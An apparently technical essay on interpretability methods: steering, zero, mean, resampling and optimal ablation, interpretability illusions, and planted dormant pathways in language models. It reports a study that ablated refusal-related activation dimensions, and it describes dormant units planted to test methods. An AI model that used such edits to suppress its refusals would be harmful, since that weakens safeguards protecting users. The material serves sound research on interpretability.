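- A *proportionality* requirement demands that changes in the cause go with changes in the effect. The verdict fails, as it should, because a different judge can change it. Blanchard rejects the requirement partly because a shot at close range doesn't always kill, so the gun would arguably fail too.

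Premise 1 also covers the judge example. An acquittal removes the first judge's nervousness if her own vote brings it about, but not if the second judge's vote does, so the verdict has no determinate effect on her nervousness. The gun example is less of a problem for premise 1 than for proportionality, because premise 1 applies to a stated set of permitted realizations, which can exclude shots that miss. Blanchard leaves the dilemma open, but thinks the best hope is a principled rule for when an intervention on a whole may change its parts.

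### Two explanations for conflicting results

The distinction between a realization and a side effect is clearer in medicine. Hernan and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is poorly defined, because reducing obesity through exercise would lower mortality more than reducing it through diet. They suggested that policymakers study diet and exercise instead. Dong replies that such a difference has two possible explanations, only one of which counts against obesity as a cause.

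In an invented example, three trials produce the same weight loss, but mortality falls by 5 percentage points with exercise, 3 with diet and 2 with surgery. One explanation is that obesity has a single effect, so this weight loss always lowers mortality by 3 points. The differences are then side effects of the treatments. Exercise also strengthens the heart, which lowers mortality by another 2 points, and surgery carries risks that raise it by 1. The other explanation is that fat is more harmful in some parts of the body than in others, and the three treatments remove it from different places. In that case obesity has no single effect, even if none of the treatments has side effects.

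We can't determine from the trials alone which explanation is right. Dong points out that the answer depends on how excess fat causes disease, which Hernan and Taubman did not address. If the problem is side effects, researchers may be able to correct for them. They could estimate how much exercise lowers mortality other than by reducing weight and subtract that amount, or measure an intermediate variable such as fitness and adjust for it. If the problem is the location of the fat, there is nothing to subtract, and researchers need a finer variable.

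Dong calls interventions with side effects "ham-handed" or "fat-handed". *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) also uses "fat-handed" to explain how interventions relate a whole to its parts, so the term does not distinguish a side effect from a realization.

People can become fitter without losing fat, so fitness is clearly separate from obesity. An activation state has no such obvious division into separate variables. On Blanchard's reading of Woodward, a supervenience base consists of variables from a minimal set that determines S. For S = h₁ + h₂, that set is h₁ and h₂. Changes to these variables don't count as side effects, so the edit (2, 0), which adds 2 to h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged, has none. But a researcher can also describe the same state by the sum h₁ + h₂ and the difference h₁ − h₂. The sum alone determines S, so the difference is outside the base. The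 edit raises the difference by 2, which is a side effect under this description if the behavior depends on the difference.

This choice of coordinates does not change the edits' results. For the earlier behavior 3h₁ − h₂, the edits (2, 0) and (1, 1) have different effects in any coordinates. The coordinates only determine whether we call that difference a failure of premise 1 or of premise 2.

### The smallest edit and the typical edit

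To say that an edit changed too much, a researcher needs a standard for how the rest of the state should change when S does. At least two are reasonable. Let S = h₁, so w = (1, 0), and suppose that h₂ is on average twice h₁ in natural runs. For example, h₁ might track how positive a review is and h₂ how informal it is, in data where positive reviews tend to be informal. Suppose the researcher wants to raise S by 1.

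- The *smallest* edit is (1, 0). It is the shortest vector that does the job, and it changes nothing perpendicular to w.
- The *typical* edit is (1, 2). It also changes h₂ by as much as h₂ usually changes when S rises by 1.

The typical edit adds 2 to h₂ and the smallest edit leaves h₂ unchanged, so whether that 2 is unnecessary or required depends on which edit we take as the standard. Which edit is smallest also depends on how we measure length. Suppose that h₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and that h₂ varies around 2h₁ with a standard deviation of 1. If we measure distance in these standard deviations, the edit (1, 0) has length √5, or about 2.2, and the edit (1, 2) has length 1.

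The smallest edit that raises w·h by δ is δw/(w·w), and the typical edit is δΣw/(w·Σw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural states. For a least-squares probe trained on a yes-or-no label, Σw points along the difference in means. So of the two most obvious ways to steer, adding the probe's weights is the smallest edit and adding the difference in means is the typical edit for the same readout.

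Much of a difference-in-means edit can have no effect on a probe's readout. Judging by the cosines that Sadeghi and Becker measured for one of their more accurate probes, the part of the edit that leaves the readout unchanged is 89–97% as long as the whole edit.

The table shows how the edits affect two behaviors in the example. The effect on h₁h₂ depends on the starting state, so the edits for that behavior start from (1, 1).

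| Edit | Change in S | Change in h₁ + h₂ | Change in h₁h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical, (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Difference between them, (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For h₁ + h₂, the correction Dong describes for obesity works. The edit (0, 2) has an effect of 2 without changing S, and subtracting this from 3 gives 1, the effect of the smallest edit. For h₁h₂, subtracting 2 from 5 gives 3 instead of 1, because the two changes reinforce each other. Subtraction is reliable only if the effects are roughly additive.

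Which edit is better depends on the question. The typical edit better shows how the model would behave on an ordinary input with a higher S. But two thirds of its effect on h₁ + h₂ comes from h₂, which varies with S because earlier layers compute both, not because S affects it. The smallest edit leaves out this contribution, though it separates quantities that normally vary together. The choice between the edits doesn't matter for the claim if both have about the same effect. Otherwise, the researcher should report both results.

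Anthropic's emotion experiment used the same vector for the readout and the edit, so the edit had the smallest Euclidean length of any that would change the readout by the same amount. But adding a vector v also changes the projection onto any other vector u by u·v, so the edit raised the readout of every emotion whose vector pointed in a similar direction.

### What control edits rule out

Researchers often look for side effects by comparing their edit with control edits. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used two kinds of control. They asked five language models how much responsibility or blame a person deserved for a bad outcome, on a scale from "no" to "high". They trained probes for five factors, such as whether the person acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm, and steered the models along each probe's direction.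 They predicted that strengthening a factor would raise the judgment and weakening the factor would lower it.

One control steered in a random direction, and the other used a probe trained the same way on shuffled labels. Both matched the real edit in layer, token position, sign and length. An edit passed if it moved the judgment in the predicted direction on significantly more than half of the test questions, compared with each control and with the unedited model. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, factor and type of judgment passed, compared with 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the final layer. The edits for intention and duty passed in every model at 60% and 80% depth, for both responsibility and blame.

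The random-direction comparison rules out that any push of that size would have had the same effect. This is a fairly weak test, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w and probably to most other directions the model uses. The comparison doesn't show whether the real edit worked through its readout or through something else that changed along the same direction.

Shuffled labels make a better comparison in one respect, because a probe trained on them still reflects the training procedure and the way activations vary, but not the concept. If the real probe does better, the concept's labels must have contributed something, though not necessarily information about the concept. If the stories about intentional acts also described worse injuries, a probe for intention could partly track severity and still beat the shuffled probe.

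Yu and colleagues guarded against some of these alternatives by removing from each probe's direction most of what it shared with the other four. An edit for intention therefore barely changed the readouts for duty and the other factors. This guards against the possibility that one of those four factors explains the edit's effect, provided that their probes capture what the model uses. It doesn't guard against severity or any other factor without a probe.

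Measuring other behaviors can reveal effects that are too general. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied five categories of request that models often refuse, including requests for copyrighted material and for help with scams. For each category, they compared activations under instructions to comply and to refuse, and found the two dimensions that captured the most variation in the difference. They removed these two dimensions from the activations and measured the change in the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". The table gives the average size of this change over the last 12 layers.

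| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

These edits easily pass the random control, with effects 147 to 319 times as large, but they affect the other categories 91–96% as much as their own. Someone who tested only copyright requests could have concluded that they had found what specifically controls copyright refusals, even though the edit changed refusals of all kinds. One likely reason is that the edited dimensions still included the model's general decision to refuse or comply. Sharma and colleagues removed this shared part when measuring the overlap between categories, but not when making the edits. Some spillover is also unsurprising because the categories are closely related, with the model choosing between the same two words in each.

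An edit that affects other behaviors doesn't necessarily have a side effect, because S itself may cause several things, as obesity contributes to several diseases. A side effect can also be present when only the measured behavior changes. In the two-entry example, h₂ could influence only that behavior, and the typical edit would then look specific.

A more direct control is to split the steering vector d into a part along w and a perpendicular remainder r, and test each separately. Adding r doesn't change the readout. If r alone produces most of the effect, the change in the readout can't be the main cause, whether we call r a side effect or part of the realization. If r alone does nothing and the part along w reproduces the full effect, including r in d made no difference on those prompts. If neither part does much alone but the two together do, as can happen when a behavior depends on a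 product like h₁h₂, the effect comes from the combination, and no subtraction can attribute it to the readout.

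## Removing a statistic by ablation

Researchers steer to raise or lower a statistic, and they ablate to remove it. Every entry of h has to hold some number, so removing a statistic means setting it to a reference value. The researcher has to choose both that value and one of its realizations. In medicine, removal is often the simpler case because a patient can go untreated, which has no equivalent in a network. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* has to allow for transplanted livers of different quality, but survival without a transplant has only one version.

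### Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation

Let a(x) be the value of some part of the network on the input x, such as the output of an *attention head*, a component that moves information between token positions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several replacements for it, including these four:

| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
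| Mean | E[a(X′)], the average over a set of inputs |
| Resampling | a(X′), the value on another input X′ drawn at random |
| Optimal | the constant a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] |

Here M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X, a) is its output when the part has the value a, and L measures the difference between them. Researchers find the optimal constant by gradient descent.

Three toy cases show how the methods differ. In each, the later layers compute a behavior y from a, and the loss is the average squared change in y.

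| Case | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is always 5, y = a | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a is 1 or −1 equally often, y = a² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a is 1 or −1 equally often, y = a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, only zero ablation has an effect, because the part contributes the same amount on every input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the second case, *a* never takes its mean value, so mean ablation changes *y* even though swapping one natural value for another does not. In the third, resampling doubles the loss because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance.

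Li and Janson distinguish two ways that a replacement can harm performance: it can delete information about the input, or it can *spoof* the later layers by giving them false information. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses, so they attribute any loss beyond that minimum to spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. By this measure, most of the apparent importance of a typical component came from the replacement value. But if a component gives the same signal on every test prompt, as in the first toy case, its loss under optimal ablation is zero even if the model would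 fail without the signal.

### Removing one direction

A researcher can ablate a readout w·h with the same formula that brings a readout to a chosen value in steering. For a reference value s\* and a vector d with w·d ≠ 0, the edited state is

h′ = h + [(s\* − w·h)/(w·d)] d.

The usual formula, h − (v·h)v, is the case where w and d are both the unit vector v and s\* is 0. Setting s\* to the readout's average gives mean ablation, and taking s\* from another run gives resampling.

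Zero is often a poor reference value for a readout. Suppose w·h averages 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to 0 moves every statement well past the typical false one, so the edit steers the model toward "false" even though the researcher meant only to remove the information.

The choice of d determines the realization. In the earlier example, S = h₁ and h₂ is on average twice h₁. Assuming both entries average zero, the table shows two ways of setting S to 0.

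| Original state | After moving along (1, 0) | After moving along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) | (0, 7) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| (−2, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, 1) |

Both edits are projections (applying either a second time changes nothing), and both fix the readout at 0. If the behavior is h₁ + h₂, the first edit lowers it by 3 for the state (3, 7) and the second lowers it by 9. The two edits also leave different information behind. After the first, h₂ still ranks the three states in the same order as S did, so later layers could recover much of what the researcher meant to remove.

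*LEACE* (2023) gives a general method for preventing this. It proves that no linear probe can predict a concept from the edited states if and only if the edit removes the covariance between the states and the concept. It then derives the edit that does this while changing the states least on average, with the mean as the reference value. In the example, this edit is the projection along (1, 2).

More than one projection can meet this requirement. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, compared three that subtract a multiple of the same vector d from each state but use different weights w to calculate that multiple. They used each projection to remove gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama-2-7B, then measured how strongly the model's choice between "he" and "she" depended on stereotypes and on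 facts, such as a waitress being a woman. Each number is the factor by which the odds of "he" were multiplied when the stereotype or factual score rose by one unit.

| Projection | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

The three methods had similar effects on the use of stereotypes, but SAL cut the factor for facts by more than half, while SPLICE, which preserves the covariance with the factual score, raised it by more than half. "Removing the stereotype direction" can therefore refer to different edits.

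Removing a direction v also weakens any feature whose direction is not orthogonal to v. If another feature has a direction u at cosine ρ to v, subtracting the component along v leaves u with √(1 − ρ²) of its length, or 44% when ρ is 0.9. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied small networks in which two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions. Removing B's direction reduced the detection of B to chance, as intended, but also raised the squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. A different projection can remove v and keep u intact unless ρ is 1 or −1, but the paper proves that this projection must stretch some other states by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9.

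### Comparing ablation types on the same component

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) found a very large difference between ablation types in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. They studied *registers*, extra tokens that some image models use alongside the tokens for image patches. In a small version of DINOv3, they replaced the registers' activations after every layer with zeros, averages over 5,000 images, random noise of the same mean and variance, or their activations on other images. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the patches' activations with and without the edit.

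| Replacement | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0.584 |
| Mean | 62.1% | 78.6% | 0.999 |
| Noise | 62.0% | 78.6% | 0.998 |
| Other images | 62.0% | 78.6% | 0.998 |

Parodi and colleagues conclude that the model needs plausible register values but not the ones that belong to the image. Someone who tried only zeros would have concluded that it relies heavily on the image-specific information in the registers. The other replacements hardly disturbed DINOv3's patches, so they were a mild test. But in an older model, DINOv2 with registers, they disturbed the patches more (similarities of about 0.95) and still left accuracy within half a percentage point of normal. Mean ablation can also detect dependence, since accuracy fell to chance (0.1%) when the researchers applied it to the token that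 summarizes the whole image.

The ablation types agree better in several studies of language models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered for math word problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, compared with about 6 for five random heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the two methods on *circuits*, sets of components that an algorithm had identified as responsible for a task. Across six tasks and five models, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97.

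Some of this agreement is almost automatic. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the correlation was 0.988 or higher in five language models whose average activations were nearly zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation inserted nearly the same number. In GPT-2, whose averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. A high correlation across many components or tasks doesn't guarantee that the methods agree on the one a researcher cares about.

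### What resampling estimates

VanderWeele and Hernan showed that a treatment with several versions has a definite average effect once researchers specify how often each version occurs. Resampling applies this idea to ablation. On an input x, it estimates the average of y(x, a(X′)), where y(x, a) is the behavior on x when the part has the value a, and a(X′) is the part's value on an input X′ drawn from a stated set. This average can be well defined even when setting a statistic to a value has no single effect. In the linear example with S = h₁ + h₂ and y = 3h₁ − h₂, the states with S = 0 have the form (t, −t) and give y = 4t, so setting S = 0 doesn't determine y. But if the researcher draws from natural states with S = 0 whose average t is 0.5, the average y is 2. A different set of prompts might have an average t of −0.25 and give an average y of −1, which is also correct, so the average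 is meaningful only when the set of prompts is specified.

As with total cholesterol, the average can hide differences between realizations. If t is 2 in half of the draws and −1 in the other half, y is 8 or −4 and never close to its average of 2. Reporting the spread as well would therefore help.

Ordinary resampling varies the value of S and its realization together, but a researcher can separate them afterward by grouping the draws by their value of S. If y varies much less within groups than between them, S predicts the result well, and different realizations of the same value mostly produce similar results. If y varies about as much within each group as it does overall, S is of little use for predicting the edit's effect. This analysis requires no new runs if the original ablation has enough draws in each group.

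### From ablation to necessity

A behavior can deteriorate after an ablation even if it doesn't need what was removed, though researchers often conclude that it does. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff et al., 2015) describes a well-known example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing a brain area called Nif in zebra finches severely degraded their learned songs. But after permanent damage to Nif, birds recover their songs without help, which shows that they can sing them without that area.

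The explanation is that abruptly silencing Nif disturbed HVC, a downstream area that helps control song, so HVC could no longer function properly. After a permanent lesion, both HVC and the song returned to normal within days. The researchers found a similar contrast between silencing and lesions in rats, for learned movements that involve the motor cortex.

But recovery doesn't prove that an area is unimportant in a healthy animal. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Losing either one causes only temporary problems, while losing both causes lasting ones. Each area can apparently compensate for the loss of the other, so a researcher who studied only single lesions would underestimate the importance of both.

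Ablation in a language model resembles temporary silencing, because the weights stay fixed and the later layers have no time to readjust. A drop in performance may therefore come from disruption, as it did in the finches. Ablating a component and then briefly retraining the network would be closer to the permanent lesion. If the behavior returned quickly, it would not depend on that particular component, although the retraining might have created a new way to produce it.

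Language models can also compensate within a single forward pass, which researchers call *self-repair*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares self-repair with the finch experiments. It cites Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that when they ablated an attention head, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. The measured drop is then smaller than the head's own contribution, and a drop of zero doesn't show that the head does nothing in natural runs.

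The final normalization can partly compensate for an ablation even without a backup component. Suppose that the final activation state is (6, 6, 7), with norm 11, and that a token's logit is ten times the first entry divided by the norm, or 5.5. One head contributed (4, 3, 1) to this state. Ablating that head leaves (2, 3, 6), which has norm 7 and gives a logit of 2.9. If the norm had stayed at 11, the logit would have been 1.8. Dividing by the smaller norm therefore offsets more than a quarter of the loss.

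To check for compensation, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their values from the run without ablation. They can also ablate suspected backups together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

A null result can also come from the measurement. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on arithmetic, where its accuracy was already 0%, so no ablation could lower it. On a task that involved copying a word from earlier in the prompt, accuracy was 99.5%, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer. The ablation can also be implemented incorrectly. Huang found that some existing code meant to ablate one head instead zeroed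 part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all the heads together. The effects measured with that code had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of the correct ablation.

When an ablation hurts performance, the main question is whether removing something else would have hurt it as much. Huang used half of the copying examples to choose the five most important heads, then zeroed each of them on the other half. The log-probability fell by an average of 0.41, versus 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. But zeroing the five heads also affected arithmetic. The difference between their effects on the two tasks was not significantly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.27 in a larger repeat), so part of their effect on copying may have been general disruption.

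Li and Subramani found the same problem in larger models. Their circuits usually passed a test of necessity, because ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size and type. Yet when the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Such a circuit is necessary for its task largely because the model needs it for other tasks too. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points, but the neurons varied greatly between examples.

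### Combining ablation with steering

Ablation can supplement a steering result with evidence about natural runs. A large steering vector might cause refusals even if the readout hardly varies between ordinary prompts, and then the readout can't explain why the model refuses some and not others. Mean ablation changes each run only by the amount its readout differs from the average. If this changes the behavior, the natural differences along that direction probably matter. In the emotion experiment, researchers could set the "blissful" readout to its average over all 64 activities and see whether Claude's preferences weakened.

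But steering and ablation usually test the same realizations. Adding αv and subtracting (v·h)v both move the state along v, by different amounts. In the linear example, moving along (1, 1) changes y by 1 per unit of S in both steering and ablation. Moving along (1, 0) changes y by 3 per unit of S. The two experiments can therefore agree perfectly even though premise 1 is false. Both also change any other feature that v affects, so they share those side effects.

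Ablating the readout twice, setting it to the same reference value along a different vector each time, would test premise 1 in a way that steering along a single vector cannot.

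## Edited states that the model does not reach on its own

Premise 3 is that an edit produced the behavior through the natural mechanism. The behavior alone can't establish this, because the edit may have worked through a hidden pathway that is inactive in natural runs.

### A patch that works through an inactive coordinate

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a small example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For an input x, a network sets three coordinates to a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and then outputs 2b + c. The output always equals x because c transmits it. Coordinate a also equals x but has no effect on the output. Coordinate b is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 without intervention but would change the output if it took any other value.

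Suppose a researcher believes the network represents x along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The readout along v is (a + b)/√2, which predicts x without error. To test this, the researcher patches along v from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1. The two readouts differ by √2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1, 0) to the state (−1, 0, −1).

| State | a | b | c | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source run, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
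| Target run, x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Target patched along v | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Target with only a patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −1 |
| Target with only b patched | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −1 |

Patching along v sets the readout to its value from the source run, and the output changes as the researcher predicted. But the patch leaves c at its old value, and the output changes because b goes from 0 to 1. The direction v correlates with x only through a and influences the output only through b. DAS looks for directions whose swaps succeed, and that criterion does not favor c over v.

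Two of the edits in the table give the same readout but different outputs, so premise 1 also fails if both edited states are permitted realizations. If only natural states are permitted, (1, 0, 1) is the only one with a readout of 0.71, so premise 1 holds trivially and the problem lies only in premise 3.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to favor the other name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a running total to which each component adds its output. The layer 8 MLP, a block of neurons, contributes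 little to this task. Its output weights map 3,072 neuron values to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons have no effect on anything later.

The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the original difference in logits. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

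| What the patch copies | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches do about the same thing. (Every direction there is read by some later component, so "ignored" in this column means not read by the three main heads that copy the name.) In the MLP, patching one direction has a large effect, but copying all 3,072 values, which also copies that direction, slightly strengthens the right answer. The effect therefore depends on mixing part of one run's MLP state with the rest of another's. The direction splits much as v does in the toy network, into an ignored part of length 0.65 and a remainder of length 0.75.

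### Wu and colleagues' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped invent DAS, agree that such directions in MLPs "will be common" but reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in many directions, including some that later weights ignore, so a direction that represents something will usually have an ignored part. They regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations that a good method should be able to discover.

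They also argue that the test of removing the ignored part can reject a correct explanation. In the toy network, the right direction is c alone, or (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector has only 20% of the original effect. The misleading direction v keeps 40%, so the right direction does worse on the test. But if the researcher first rescales the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, both directions keep 100% of their effect. Either way, the test can't identify the right direction in this network, because there is only one output and every remainder points the same way. The test has a better chance of working in an MLP with 768 outputs, where remainders can point in different directions.

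Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own replication, DAS reached 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a partial effect matters because several components usually share a task. The unedited model favors the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of that logit difference leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change for one direction in one component. Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, is weaker evidence. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and Wu and colleagues point out that it would probably not work on others.

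Part of the dispute is about whether to call b dormant. In the toy network, 2b equals (a + b) − (a − b), so one can also say that two directions both affect the output and that their contributions cancel in natural runs. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely in GPT-2, because they could find an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The choice of description doesn't matter for premise 3. Either way, the pair (a, b) has no net effect on the output in a natural run, and the patch works by giving it one.

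### Why patches leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues show that partial patches almost inevitably produce unnatural states. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. Patching individual coordinates stays within the natural set only if every combination of their natural values occurs naturally. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. For a swap along some other direction, the box must line up with that direction. If two coordinates are correlated, as most are, the natural states don't fill the box.

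They then measured this in Llama models for three kinds of edit: adding a difference in means, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, and DAS swaps. In each case, the edited states as a group were farther from natural states than a comparable group of natural states was.

A test that requires some prompt to produce exactly the edited state would be too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, steered states almost surely match no prompt's state. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so there are only countably many, and the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Even a vector built to match one of these states at one token will almost surely fail to match one at the next. Nearly every steering experiment therefore fails the test, even when the edit doesn't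 change how the later layers work.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

The simplest harmless edit adds a vector u for which Wu = 0, where W is the next layer's weight matrix. Then W(h + u) = Wh, and everything after that layer is the same however unnatural h + u may be. Another harmless edit combines familiar values in a new way. Suppose that the later layers use only the sign of h₂, and that h₂ is 1 when h₁ is low and 3 when h₁ is high. A patch that combines a high h₁ with h₂ = 1 creates a pair that the model never produces on its own, but h₂ is still positive, so the behavior is unaffected.

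For the harmful case, Grant and colleagues constructed a small network with four inputs. Its three units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the units sum to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states, and the mean of the A states minus the mean of the B states is d = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

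| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + d | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + d | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the steering vector d changes the answer to "A" in both B states, and neither edited state occurs naturally. From B₂, d works through unit 1, which also produces the answer for A₁. From B₁, it works through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states, so only this edit uses a hidden pathway.

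A hidden pathway can also change the output only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, whose score is unit 3 plus a context value minus 1. When the context value is below 1, C's score is negative in every natural run, and the network never answers C. After the edit to B₁, the network answers C when the context value is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only prompts with context values below 0.75 would see only the intended effect.

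Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The claim that adding d makes the network answer "A" holds for both B states, but the stronger claim that d reproduces what the network does on A inputs is false for B₁. Grant and colleagues did not find a general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence, and in a real model nobody knows in advance which edits work for the wrong reason.

### Planting hidden pathways

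Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways of their own to four language models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). The models' two tasks were to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and "he" or "she" for someone such as a king.

Each planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any of their prompts, so the unit stays silent in every natural run and the model's answers don't change. An edit that pushes x past the threshold turns the unit on. They planted 24 units at a time, half of them designed to push toward one of the two answers, and varied where the output went:

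- *silent*: new units that write directly to the residual stream;
- *hijack*: extra input to one existing neuron;
- *distributed*: extra input to 64 existing neurons;
- *in-range*: extra input to 128 neurons, each limited to values it takes naturally, so that only the combination is unusual.

They then ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using full patches, differences in means and several versions of DAS. They identified which successes depended on the planted units by repeating runs with those units switched off. If an edit produced the intended answer but the answer reverted with the units off, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

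### Why distance from natural states misses the problem

An obvious first check is how far the edited state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two measures: the distance to the nearest natural state, and a local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. They evaluated each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine success (0.5 for guessing).

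On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every kind of pathway. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. This may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways, since passing a threshold by one standard deviation was enough to shift the logit difference by about 3. With weaker pathways, the wrong-mechanism edits might have had to be larger, which would have made them easier to detect. On the agreement task, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62, so distance was at best slightly informative.

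The nearest-neighbor check is especially insensitive in high dimensions. Suppose 4,095 entries of h vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one more entry has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Two natural states are typically about 90 apart. Raising the low-variance entry by 5 moves it 50 standard deviations from its usual value, but increases the typical distance to another natural state by only about 0.15%. If a later unit responds to that entry, the edit could have a large effect that the check would hardly detect. Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its own variation, would detect this edit. In the experiments, it did well on some tasks and worse than guessing on others.

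### Clamping the later neurons

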